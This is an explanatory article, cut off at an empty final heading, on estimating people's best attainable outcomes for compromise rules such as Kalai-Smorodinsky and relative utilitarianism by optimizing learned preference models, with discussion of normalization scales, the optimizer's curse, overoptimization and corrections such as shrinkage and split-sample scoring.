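# Estimating each person's best attainable outcome by optimizing a learned model of their preferences

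## Best attainable outcomes and why some compromise rules need them

An AI system that acts for two people with different wishes needs a rule for compromising between them. Economists and philosophers have worked on such rules since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly in bargaining theory and social choice theory. Several of the best-known rules require a number for each person that measures how good things could get for that person if nobody else's wishes counted. Bargaining theorists call this the person's ideal point, and it is hard to find. One way to find it is to fit a statistical model to the person's choices and have the AI search everything it could do for the plan that the model scores highest. People disagree about whether this search returns the right number, and about whether a fair scale should depend on that number at all.

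Suppose Ana and Ben own a farm together and have an AI run it. Ana wants meadows and birds, and Ben wants income from wheat. The AI could use the whole farm for meadow, use it all for wheat, or split it evenly between the two.

### Utilities have no common scale

A utility function represents a person's preferences as numbers. In John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 version, the person's choices among gambles determine the numbers. Suppose Ana's favourite plan (all meadow) has the value 10 and her least favourite (all wheat) has the value 0. She can have half meadow and half wheat for certain, or take a gamble between the two extremes. If she is indifferent when the gamble has a 70% chance of all meadow, the half-and-half plan gets the value 7.

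Ana's choices between gambles determine where the 7 lies between the two ends of her scale, but not which numbers go at the ends. Her utility function is therefore "unique up to positive affine transformation", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it. This means that all her numbers can be multiplied by any positive constant, and any constant can be added to them, and they will describe her preferences equally well. The same is true of Ben's numbers, with constants of his own. As a result, the most obvious compromise rule, adding up the utilities and picking the plan with the largest sum, doesn't work.

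| Plan | Ana | Ben | Sum | Ben × 5 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All meadow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Half and half | 7 | 6 | **13** | 30 | 37 |
| All wheat | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 | **50** |

Ben's preferences are the same in both columns, but the winner changes from half and half to all wheat. Rules that don't add utilities face problems too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that with more than two options and this kind of utility, no rule for ranking the options can meet Kenneth Arrow's conditions for a reasonable social choice. A rule therefore has to use further information or give up one of the conditions.

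### Policies, anchors and the normalized scale

Three plans are a caricature of what the AI could do. A *policy* here means a complete plan, one that settles what the AI does in every situation it may meet, from a dry spring to a collapse in the wheat price. The *feasible set* contains every policy that the AI can carry out; the same term also covers the utility vectors which those policies can produce, and diagrams show this second set. Write $\Pi$ for the feasible policies and $U_i(\pi)$ for the utility that person $i$ can expect from policy $\pi$. The person's ideal point is then

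$$m_i=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}U_i(\pi).$$

For a group, the ideal point is the list of these values, and usually no single policy reaches them all, because the farm cannot be all meadow and all wheat at once. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, calls the list the "utopian point" for that reason. (Political scientists use "ideal point" for something else, a voter's or legislator's favourite position, which they infer from data such as roll-call votes, as *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) describes.)

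The other end of the scale is the *lower anchor*, the outcome that gets the value 0. Bargaining theorists usually take the outcome that follows if the parties reach no agreement, and call it the disagreement point. Suppose Ana and Ben would have to sell the farm, and that on the original scales the sale is worth 2 to Ana and 1 to Ben. With $d_i$ for the utility of the lower anchor, *normalization* replaces each raw utility by

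$$\hat u_i(\pi)=\frac{U_i(\pi)-d_i}{m_i-d_i}.$$

If the three plans were the whole feasible set, half and half would give Ana $(7-2)/(10-2)=0.625$ and Ben $(6-1)/(10-1)=0.556$. If Ben's numbers were all multiplied by five, his score would still be $(30-5)/(50-5)=0.556$. The subtraction cancels any constant added to a person's numbers, and the division cancels any constant they are multiplied by.

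The normalized utility is the fraction of the way from the lower anchor to the person's best attainable outcome. Peitler argues that these fractions, unlike raw utilities, allow meaningful comparison across people. But normalizing this way violates one of Arrow's conditions, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the ranking of two options not depend on what other options exist. A new policy that is wonderful for Ben raises $m_2$ and shrinks all his other normalized utilities, which can change the ranking of two existing options even if nobody ever adopts the new one.

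### Two rules that use the ideal point

The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* gives everyone the same fraction of the way to their ideal point, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

$$\pi_{KS}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\min_i\;\frac{U_i(\pi)-d_i}{m_i-d_i}.$$

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that for two people exactly one solution satisfies their four axioms. The first three require that no available alternative makes one person better off without hurting the other, that people in symmetric positions get the same, and that rescaling someone's utility does not change the outcome. The distinctive fourth axiom, individual monotonicity, requires that a person does not end up with less when the feasible set grows and the other person's best attainable utility stays the same.

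The rule has a simple picture. Plot one person's utility on each axis, draw a straight line from the lower anchors to the ideal point, and stop where the line crosses the frontier of the feasible set. Binois, Picheny and colleagues (2019), in *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization*, use this construction to choose among engineering designs with up to nine conflicting objectives, and they warn that the answer depends strongly on the disagreement point. The same geometry makes it depend on the ideal point, which fixes the other end of the line. (With three or more people, or a frontier with gaps, the line may miss the frontier or several options may tie on the smallest fraction. The usual repair is to compare the second-smallest fraction as well, then the third.)

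In an example with real data from *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) fit a single model that predicts North Dakota workers' income from their age, treating white and non-white workers as the two bargaining parties. Each group's lower anchor is the accuracy of guessing the average, and its ideal point is the accuracy of the best model fitted to that group alone. The non-white group has roughly ten times as much accuracy to gain as the white group. A rule that minimizes the largest absolute shortfall from the ideal point gives the non-white group 82% of its possible gain and leaves the white group at −74%, which is less accurate than guessing the average. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each group 57% of its possible gain.

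The second rule is *relative utilitarianism*, which adds up the normalized utilities and picks the policy with the largest sum:

$$\pi_{RU}\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\sum_i\frac{U_i(\pi)-d_i}{m_i-d_i}.$$

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule of that name as the only one that satisfies weakened versions of Arrow's axioms. They scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1. Peitler sets 0 at the disagreement point and considers only options that leave nobody below it.

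Both rules are easy to compute when both lower anchors are 0, both ideal points are 1, and the frontier is the quarter circle $u_1^2+u_2^2=1$. Kalai-Smorodinsky requires equal fractions, so $u_1=u_2$, hence $2u_1^2=1$ and $u_1=1/\sqrt2\approx0.707$. Relative utilitarianism maximizes $u_1+u_2$. The maximum is where the frontier has slope −1, so that a small step along it lowers one person's utility by as much as it raises the other's. On a quarter circle, this is the midpoint. Both rules give (0.707, 0.707).

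Relative utilitarianism and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree here because the frontier is symmetric and bulges outward. They would disagree if the frontier were two straight pieces, one from (0, 1) to (0.8, 0.6) and the other from there to (1, 0). Relative utilitarianism would pick the corner at (0.8, 0.6), where the sum is 1.4. Kalai-Smorodinsky would pick (0.667, 0.667), where both people score the same but the sum is only 1.33.

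Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarianism disagree most over a single thing that only one person can have. If lotteries are allowed, Kalai-Smorodinsky prescribes a coin flip. Relative utilitarianism treats giving the thing to Ana, giving it to Ben and flipping a coin as equally good. It also treats all divisions of a dollar between two risk-neutral people as equally good. Peitler regards these ties as a merit, because an arbitrator who values a lottery by averaging the values of its outcomes cannot think a coin flip better than both of its results. Anyone who values an equal chance for its own sake will regard the ties as a flaw.

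Some compromise rules don't need an ideal point. The oldest bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950, maximizes the product of everyone's gains over the disagreement point. Multiplying Ben's utilities by five multiplies every product by five, so the same option wins, and Nash's rule needs only the lower anchors. On the quarter circle it also picks (0.707, 0.707). It tends to react more strongly than Kalai-Smorodinsky to one party's bargaining advantage, according to *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026), which also cites an experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello in which people preferred a solution closer to Kalai-Smorodinsky.

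### Turning choices into a score

Han and colleagues could compute their ideal points directly because they had the data that measure each group's accuracy. No data set measures Ana's utility directly, but she can make choices, and a *preference model* (a "reward model" in machine learning) can learn from those choices to score any outcome, including ones she has never seen.

The standard method goes back to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. Show the person two outcomes at a time and record which one she picks. Then assume that each outcome $a$ has a score $r(a)$, and that the chance of her picking $a$ over $b$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

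$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the model means adjusting the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is done by minimizing the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen}\succ\text{rejected})$, the loss given in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026). If the scores put $a$ ahead by 2 and the person chooses $a$, the loss is 0.13; if she chooses $b$, it is 2.13. Because confident wrong predictions add so much to the loss, fitting shifts the scores to avoid them.

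When the outcomes are texts, developers commonly start from a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the whole network on the comparisons.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the gaps between scores, so it doesn't change the model's predictions. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey of the method, notes that comparisons identify only differences in reward. The scale of the scores in this model reflects how consistently a person chooses. If Ben wavers less than Ana, his scores will spread further apart, whether or not he cares more about the farm. Two people's raw scores are therefore no more comparable than their raw utilities, and a compromise rule has to normalize them too. Gaps in score match gaps in utility only if the odds of a choice follow the utility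 gap, as the model assumes.

From here on, the *model score* is the score the preference model assigns to an outcome, and the *true utility* is what the outcome is worth to the person.

### Searching for the highest score

The AI can use the preference model to search for the policy that scores highest. The simplest method is *best-of-n*, in which a starting policy, such as a language model's ordinary behaviour, produces $n$ candidates (for the farm, $n$ management plans) and the AI keeps the one the preference model scores highest. A larger $n$ makes the search more extensive. The main alternative is to train the policy itself, adjusting it step by step toward outputs with higher scores.

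Either way the result drifts away from the starting policy, and researchers measure the drift by *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler). For a new policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_0$ over possible outputs $x$,

$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x\pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}.$$

The divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the starting policy, then averages this over the outputs the new policy produces. It is 0 when the policies are identical. If the starting policy picks among eight plans with equal probability and the new one always picks one of them, the divergence is $\log 8$, about 2.08.

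For best-of-n, the formula $\log n-(n-1)/n$ gives a divergence of 1.40 for ten candidates and 3.62 for a hundred. It grows slowly, so a modest divergence can result from a great deal of search. The formula fails when the starting policy has few distinct outputs. With only the eight plans above, the divergence cannot exceed 2.08, even when the formula gives a larger value. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares the formula with exact values and finds that the true divergence levels off in this way.

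Developers use the measure to guard against *overoptimization*, in which raising the model score past some point stops increasing true utility or lowers it. During training, they can reduce the model score by a penalty proportional to the divergence, the usual method, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. They can also set a *divergence budget*, a hard limit on how far the optimized policy may move.

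### The optimizer's curse

Part of that worry applies even when the preference model makes only ordinary errors and each estimate is right on average, because it comes from picking the highest of several imperfect estimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth exactly 0. Someone estimates the value of each option with an independent, normally distributed error (mean 0, standard deviation 1), then chooses the option with the highest estimate. That estimate is 0.85 on average, but the chosen option is still worth 0, so the expected disappointment is 0.85.

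The expected excess grows with the number of options. For $N$ equally good options whose errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, it is $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ standard normal draws (unrelated to the ideal point $m_i$). The value of $m_N$ is 1.54 for ten options and 2.51 for a hundred. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) derives the same expression for the winning bid among $N$ noisy bidders. Positively correlated errors produce a smaller excess because they differ less from one option to another.

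The curse weakens when the options truly differ, though less than the 2006 paper reported. A simulation bug had affected the paper's figures for unequal options, but not its 0.85 for equal options, and Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction. The corrected expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than 0.22 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and 0.21 rather than 0.05 when they are two standard deviations apart.

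For an ideal point, the quantity that matters is *inflation*, the amount by which the estimated ideal point exceeds the true one, which differs slightly from disappointment. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on choosing treatments from randomized experiments, separates two measures that people often confuse. Smith and Winkler's disappointment is the top estimate minus the true value of the option chosen. Inflation corresponds to the other measure, the top estimate minus the true value of the *best* option. Inflation is never larger than disappointment, because the chosen option cannot be better than the best. In the corrected example with values one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks wrongly 27% of the time and loses at least 1 each time, so at most 0.27 of the 0.54 expected disappointment is inflation.

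Best-of-n behaves the same way. Suppose the AI draws a hundred plans for Ana, and the model scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with half of their variance coming from true utility and half from independent, normally distributed error. On average, the top score will be about 2.51, the plan with that score will be worth about 1.25 to her, and the best plan of the hundred will be worth about 1.77. Reporting 2.51 as her best attainable outcome therefore overstates the value of the best plan in the sample by roughly 0.74. But her ideal point is the maximum over everything the AI could do, and a policy outside the sample may be worth 3 to her, in which case 2.51 is still too low.

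## The case for searching everything the AI can do

The direct way to find Ana's ideal point is to search every feasible policy, and not just a sample of a hundred.

### One search for each person

For Ana and Ben the procedure runs as follows.

1. Ask each owner to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fit a separate preference model to each owner's choices.
2. Fix one feasible set for both, and pick a lower anchor for each.
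3. Optimize a policy for Ana alone, as if Ben did not exist, and then one for Ben alone.
4. Run each optimized policy many times in simulation and record its average model score. This average is the estimated ideal point.
5. Normalize both sets of scores with these values at the top, and search once more for the policy that the compromise rule picks.

If $r_i$ is the preference model of person $i$, steps 3 and 4 compute

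$$\hat\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\mathbb E_{x\sim\pi}[r_i(x)],\qquad \hat m_i=\mathbb E_{x\sim\hat\pi_i}[r_i(x)].$$

The procedure takes three searches for two people and 101 for a hundred. The policies from step 3 never have to run on the real farm, because the procedure only uses their scores.

If asked for her best outcome, Ana could only name outcomes she can imagine, and she may never have heard of flooding the lower field in winter to attract wading birds. An expert would only name outcomes the expert considers reasonable, and might be more generous to one owner than to the other. A full search is limited by what the AI can carry out, which is the same for both owners. If the preference models are right and the search is complete, $\hat m_i$ equals $m_i$ by definition. A critic then has to deny one of those two premises or argue that a fair scale needs a different number.

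The limit also keeps impossible outcomes off the scale. A reader commenting on *Intertheoretic utility comparison: simple theory* (2017), an early post on such scales, pointed out that without the limit, someone could rig the result by adding a few impossible outcomes that one party finds wonderful or dreadful and the other finds neutral. These would stretch the first party's scale without changing the second's.

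The top of the scale is the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve, not the utility of the luckiest event that could happen. If a pair of nesting cranes would delight Ana, but no policy raises the chance of cranes above 1%, then her ideal point includes only 1% of that delight.

### Armstrong's scales over policies

Stuart Armstrong generalized the idea in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018). He developed the general form with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They considered a single agent unsure which moral theory is correct, such as average or total utilitarianism, when the theories have no common unit. The same mathematics applies to two people whose preferences have no common unit.

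Armstrong takes every deterministic policy the agent can follow and computes its expected utility, so each utility function becomes a list of numbers with one entry per policy. He then rescales each list by some statistic of its own, without looking at anyone else's list. Two of the resulting scales have the ideal point at the top:

$$\text{min-max:}\;\;\frac{U_i(\pi)-\min U_i}{\max U_i-\min U_i}\qquad\qquad \text{mean-max:}\;\;\frac{U_i(\pi)-\operatorname{mean} U_i}{\max U_i-\operatorname{mean} U_i}$$

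The lower anchor of min-max is the worst policy the agent could follow. For mean-max, it is the average over all policies, usually weighted equally. Neither scale needs a disagreement point.

Armstrong finds mean-max more appealing. An agent with a single utility function is meant to move the world from what a random policy would bring about to the best it can reach, and mean-max measures that distance. He does not see why the worst policy should matter, and he worries that a scale that counts it could make extortion possible. Still, he reports with some surprise that min-max, which he calls the "dumbest" option, has the best formal properties.

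### Duplicates and irrelevant details

Suppose the AI can sow wheat in rows running north-south, east-west or diagonally, and neither Ana nor Ben cares which. "All wheat" then becomes three policies that they value equally. This doesn't change any min-max scores, because duplicating a policy can't change the best or worst value on anyone's list. Half and half still has a sum of 1.3, and each all-wheat policy still has a sum of 1.0.

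Mean-max behaves differently. The table divides each owner's original utilities by the gap between maximum and mean, and then adds them up. (It skips subtracting the mean, which lowers every plan's sum by the same amount.)

| Ways to sow wheat | Ana's gap | Ben's gap | Half and half | All wheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.33 | 4.67 | **2.90** | 2.14 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 3.50 | **2.93** | 2.86 |
| 3 | 6.60 | 2.80 | 3.20 | **3.57** |

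Each copy of the wheat plan moves Ben's average closer to his maximum. The gap between the two shrinks, which gives his utilities more weight, and with three sowing directions the whole farm goes to wheat. The averages would not change if every plan had the same number of versions, but nothing guarantees that.

Armstrong (2019), in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, concedes that the "random policy" behind mean-max is poorly defined for reasons like this. An agent that types random characters will hit on a plan with a short name more often than one with a long name. He replaces the random policy with a *random dictator*, which picks one party at random and follows the policy that is best for them, and he leaves the top of the scale unchanged. This gives Ana an even chance of 10 or 0, for an expected value of 5, however many ways there are to sow wheat.

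The new lower anchor also has a fault, which Armstrong describes as the rich getting richer. For example, suppose nine of a farm's ten owners value all meadow at 10 and all wheat at 0, while the tenth has the reverse preferences. A random dictator gives each of the nine an expected utility of 9, one short of their maximum, and gives the tenth 1, which is nine short. When each owner's utilities are divided by their gap, the nine together outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 by headcount.

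Min-max also ignores details that a policy can react to but that nobody cares about. Suppose the AI will see, before sowing, whether the seed merchant's invoice came in blue or black ink. It now has nine policies instead of three, because it can choose one plan for blue and another for black. Armstrong sketches a proof that the scale does not move. If the agent learns which world $w$ it is in before it acts, it can choose separately for each world, and so

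$$\max_{\pi}U_i(\pi)=\sum_w p_w\,\max_{\pi_w}U_{i,w}(\pi_w),$$

where $p_w$ is the probability of world $w$. The minimum and the mean split up in the same way. Two worlds that everyone regards as identical, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, contribute $(p_1+p_2)$ times their common maximum, which is what a single merged world would contribute.

Mean-max also passes this test, but a scale that gives every party's utilities the same variance fails it, because variance depends on the squares of the probabilities, and $p_1^2+p_2^2$ is smaller than $(p_1+p_2)^2$. Suppose Ana cares only about wet years and Ben only about dry ones, and the ink varies only in wet years, with even odds. Splitting the wet years by ink divides the standard deviation of Ana's utilities by $\sqrt2$ and leaves Ben's unchanged, so Ana's weight rises by 41%. Armstrong considers this a big worry because it means nobody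 can ignore irrelevant variables and work with the rest.

Mean-max has another weakness that min-max avoids. Suppose one person values nine of ten policies at 10 and the last at 0, while another values those nine at 0 and the last at 10. Their preferences are exact opposites, but the gaps between maximum and mean are 1 and 9, so mean-max gives the first person nine times the weight. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper that grew out of the same collaboration, rejects mean-max for this reason.

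### Whole policies or single decisions

The formula for merging worlds also gives a reason to scale over whole policies. If the AI's actions don't affect which situations arise, the gap between a person's best and worst policy is the probability-weighted average of their gaps in the individual situations. A situation in which Ana has little at stake adds little to her overall gap, and her wishes count for little in it. Scaling each decision separately would give her mild preference about the colour of the barn door as much weight as her wish for meadows.

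*Statistical normalization methods* favours scaling across all decisions partly for this reason. The paper also proves that scaling decision by decision can lead to cycles in the choices made. For example, when min-max is applied to two options, each person's favourite gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding up the scores amounts to a majority vote. A group of three people can then choose meadow over wheat, wheat over woodland, and woodland over meadow.

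The paper also gives a positive argument for min-max, based on the idea that each party should have an *equal say*. A person who values all policies equally has no influence on a sum of utilities, so one can measure influence by how far someone's utilities lie from the nearest flat list, in which all entries are equal. The distance between two lists is the largest difference in any single entry. The flat list nearest to Ana's 10, 7 and 0 is 5, 5 and 5, at a distance of 5, which is half her range. Because this distance is always half the range, giving everyone the same distance means giving everyone the same range, as min-max does.

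This depends heavily on the choice of distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, the same argument leads to equalizing standard deviations, and *Statistical normalization methods* tentatively favours that version. The equal-say argument therefore supports using the best attainable outcome only for someone who already thinks the extremes are what should count.

### What control over the AI is worth

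Armstrong's *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019) offers a different argument, based on how much utility a person would give up to make the decisions instead of a nemesis who wants to make things as bad for them as possible. That amount is $\max U_i-\min U_i$, the number that min-max divides by. For a jointly owned AI, it is what Ana would give up to have the machine serve her rather than oppose her.

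"Paying utility" here means accepting losses outside the matter at hand. If an hour of mending fences lowers Ana's utility by 0.5 on her scale, she would mend fences for up to 20 hours to have the AI on her side. If an hour lowers Ben's utility by 1 on his scale, he would do it for up to 10. Under min-max, Ana's 20 hours and Ben's 10 count as the same amount.

Other scales follow the same pattern but compare control with a different alternative. Mean-max uses what a person would pay to replace a random policy with their own. The Kalai-Smorodinsky scale uses what they would pay to move from the default outcome to full control. Each price reflects the gain from the alternative to the person's ideal point. Armstrong notes that people would have an incentive to lie about the price, but he regards that as unavoidable in any bargaining.

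*Gains from trade* (2013) had already raised the last of these questions. It argues that when two parties agree to pursue a shared goal, each is offering the other access to its decisions. A natural scale for each party therefore runs from 0 at the default outcome to 1 at the outcome it would get with complete control over the other's decisions. The paper calls the latter the "utopia" point, which coincides with the ideal point that Kalai and Smorodinsky use.

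Armstrong's example is a bargain between a galactic republic and a slug that may or may not own a leaf. Under min-max, satisfying the slug's wishes would take a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production. Setting the default at 0 instead shrinks the slug's utilities enormously, because it could gain a galaxy, and increases the republic's, because it could gain only a leaf, so their sum favours the republic almost entirely. Armstrong counts this in the method's favour, because a powerful party would never accept the min-max result. People who think bargains should correct differences in power will count it against the method. The slug's best outcome is a galaxy of leaves on either scale, so the reversal comes entirely from the lower anchors. The case for putting the best attainable outcome at the top of the scale therefore doesn't settle what belongs at the bottom.

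### Two systems that compute best attainable outcomes

Han and colleagues ran the one-party-at-a-time search on real data by fitting the best predictor for each group alone. They then chose the shared predictor by the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, which maximizes the smallest fraction of possible improvement that any group gets. If the available predictors include the baseline of always guessing the average, no group can end up worse off than with that baseline. The baseline gives every group a fraction of exactly 0, so the chosen predictor must give every group at least 0.

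Minimax regret, the rule that minimizes the largest absolute shortfall, offers no such protection. In the North Dakota income example, it gives white workers −74% of their potential gain and non-white workers 82%, while Kalai-Smorodinsky gives each group 57%. This happens because minimax regret compares absolute losses, and the non-white group has ten times as much to gain. Missing 18% of that gain loses about as much accuracy as the white group loses by missing 174% of its own.

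North Dakota is an extreme case, but unequal stakes are common. Han and colleagues tested 400 configurations across all 50 US states, dividing workers by sex or by race and predicting income from age, education, marital status or householder status. The ratio between the two groups' achievable gains ranged from 0.04 to 3.48, with a median of 0.80. It was between 0.8 and 1.25 in only 27% of configurations. In 26%, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other; this happened in 91 of the 200 configurations divided by race and 13 of the 200 divided by sex. In North Dakota, with education as the predictor, minimax regret gave women 58% of their possible improvement and left men 28% below the baseline.

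This is good evidence that best attainable outcomes can differ a lot between parties, and that ignoring them can leave one party worse off than with no agreement. It is little evidence about whether an AI could find such outcomes for people, because the parties here are groups in a prediction task, not people with learned utilities. For linear models with squared error, a formula gives each group's best predictor, so there is no risk of the optimizer failing to find it. The only remaining error comes from sampling, and Han and colleagues prove a bound on its effect.

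*APEX* (2026) comes closer to learned preferences. It presents a method for training an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on four scores at once: the legibility of text in the picture (OCR), freedom from distortion (DeQA), aesthetic appeal, and PickScore, a preference model fitted to people's choices between images. Each score $k$ gets a "utopia point" $U_k$. During training, the method shifts effort toward scores that are still far from theirs, using the factor

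$$1+\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{U_k-\bar R_k}{U_k}\right),$$

where $\bar R_k$ is the current average score. Two other factors measure how strongly a score responds to training and how much it conflicts with the rest. Removing the utopia-point factor reduced a measure of overall progress by about 10%.

Two of the utopia points come from models trained on a single objective. Training for legible text alone raised OCR accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, and training for PickScore alone raised PickScore from 21.72 to 23.53. These runs follow steps 3 and 4 of the procedure, with scores in place of people. The final compromise in *APEX* reached 0.83 on OCR accuracy and 23.03 on PickScore, which is 73% and 72% of the gains from training on each score alone. Training with fixed equal weights achieved 88% and 50%. *APEX* does not aim for equal fractions, but its fractions on these two scores were almost equal,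 as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires.

The utopia points for DeQA and aesthetics are estimates from the observed spread of scores, because training a specialist for every objective would have taken more resources. The DeQA estimate was 0.86 of the maximum, but the finished compromise scored 0.884. A compromise cannot beat a true utopia point, so the estimate was too low. Searching for the best attainable DeQA score might have revealed the error.

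Some systems skip the search. *ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds an "ideal reward vector" for language models from the highest score on each objective in an existing dataset. Each of those scores may come from a lucky answer that no policy could match on average, or it may be lower than a trained policy could achieve.

### What the search has to get right

The procedure assumes that the preference model is accurate at the policy the search selects, which may look like nothing in Ana's comparisons. A model that predicts her choices well among ordinary farm plans could still be far off in its score for a flooded field, and her ideal point would depend on that one score.

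The model also needs to get the values right, not just the order. It could rank every policy exactly as Ana would and still exaggerate the differences near the top. The search would then find her favourite policy but assign it the wrong value. Finding an ideal point therefore requires more of the model than finding a good plan, which only requires the right ranking. Min-max also requires an accurate score for the worst thing the AI could do, which it uses as its lower anchor, and few people have had to choose between disastrous outcomes.

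The other assumption is that the optimizer finds the maximum. With three plans to choose from in each of ten situations, there are 59,049 deterministic policies, and with a hundred situations there are about $5\times10^{47}$. A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post objected that going through all policies is often intractable, and recommended scales that can be estimated from a sample. Practical optimizers instead improve a policy step by step, and when the improvement stops, there is usually no way to tell whether a better policy exists. An incomplete search makes the estimate too low, while a model that overrates the winning policy makes it too high, and the recorded score alone does not show which error is larger.

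## The case for correcting or limiting the search

An AI that searches for Ana's best plan will tend to pick one that her preference model overrates. Someone concerned about this can still agree that the ideal point is the right number to look for and that optimizing a learned model is a sensible way to look for it. They object to the last step, in which the AI uses the winning plan's score as the top of Ana's scale. They would adjust that score, or stop the search before the model's errors largely determine which plan wins.

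### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse, also proposed a cure for it, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It treats each score as noisy evidence about true utility and combines it with what one would expect of a typical policy. If true utilities and errors are independent and normally distributed, the corrected score is

$$\tilde r(\pi)=\bar r+\lambda\,\bigl(r(\pi)-\bar r\bigr),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance}+\text{error variance}}.$$

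Here $\bar r$ is the average score, and the signal variance measures how much true utility varies between policies. Suppose the average plan scores 6 for Ana, flooding the lower field scores 14, and the signal variance is three times the error variance. Then $\lambda$ is 0.75, and the score for flooding the field drops to $6+0.75\times 8=12$.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on the curse, gives a short proof that shrinking the scores removes the expected disappointment. A policy's shrunk score is its average true utility given all the scores. The choice of winner depends only on those scores, so learning which policy won adds no information, and the winner's true utility equals its shrunk score on average. Choosing by shrunk scores is also at least as good, on average, as choosing by the original scores.

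The decisions differ only when some scores are noisier than others. A reader commenting on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*, an introduction to the subject, made up an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who trusts the labels picks that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

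To shrink Ana's scores, the AI needs both variances. It can estimate the error variance by refitting her model to random resamples of her choices and measuring how much the scores change, though this misses any error that every refit repeats. Defining a typical policy is harder. The average could cover ordinary farm plans or everything the AI could carry out, and another reader of the same introduction complained that the right starting assumption isn't obvious. The proof fails if that assumption is wrong. People who know little tend to assume too wide a spread of true utilities, which makes them shrink the scores too little.

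Shrinkage has no effect on a normalized scale if $\lambda$ is the same for all of Ana's policies and the AI shrinks all her scores, including the lower anchor. Normalization then cancels $\lambda$, just as it cancelled the factor of five in Ben's utilities. Shrinkage matters only if the errors differ between policies, which they probably do, since Ana has made many choices about meadows and none about floods.

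A shrunk score estimates the winner's value. In the earlier sample of a hundred plans, it would correctly estimate that value as 1.25, but this would underestimate the value of the best plan, which is 1.77. A Bayesian estimate of the ideal point would instead find the maximum for each possible set of true utilities that fits the evidence and average those maxima, which requires knowing how the errors of different policies are correlated.

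### Choosing with one model and scoring with another

The AI can avoid assumptions about typical policies by randomly splitting Ana's comparisons into two halves and fitting a preference model to each. It optimizes a policy against the first model and reports the second model's score for that policy. Chance errors that raised the policy's score under the first model don't carry over to the second. If the second model's scores are right on average for each policy, they are also right on average for the chosen policy.

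However, this score is too low as an estimate of the ideal point, because the first model sometimes picks the wrong policy. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proved that this underestimate can be larger than the top score's overestimate. Suppose one of Ana's two candidate policies is worth 0 and the other 2, and a model fitted to all her data has errors with standard deviation 1. The top score is too high by 0.05 on average. If the AI splits the data in half and this doubles the error variance, it picks the worse policy 16% of the time and its estimate is too low by 0.32 on average. If both policies are worth 0, the top score is too high by 0.56 on average, while the split estimate is correct on average.

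The better method therefore depends on how close the policies are, which is what the AI is trying to find out. No formula is always right on average, because the true maximum has a kink wherever the best policy changes, while any reasonable estimate varies smoothly with the data. Nobody can locate the kinks without already knowing the maximum.

Separate evaluation can also help during the search, because an algorithm that learns a policy step by step may take a maximum over noisy estimates at every step. In *Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt introduced an algorithm that uses two sets of estimates for this reason. It performed well in some settings where standard Q-learning did badly.

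The method fails when both models make the same mistake. If Ana has never been asked about standing water, neither half of her choices will show that she hates the smell. The models may also inherit errors from the language model they started from. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained five language models that differed only in their random seed, then trained five preference models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on data similar to their training data. But two preference models built from different language models picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time, while those built from the same language model tended to score each other's winners too highly.

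Starting from different language models helps, but it doesn't remove errors that come from the preference data. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with reinforcement learning, an evaluator fitted to the same preference data showed less damage from overoptimization than one that was not.

### Pessimistic scores

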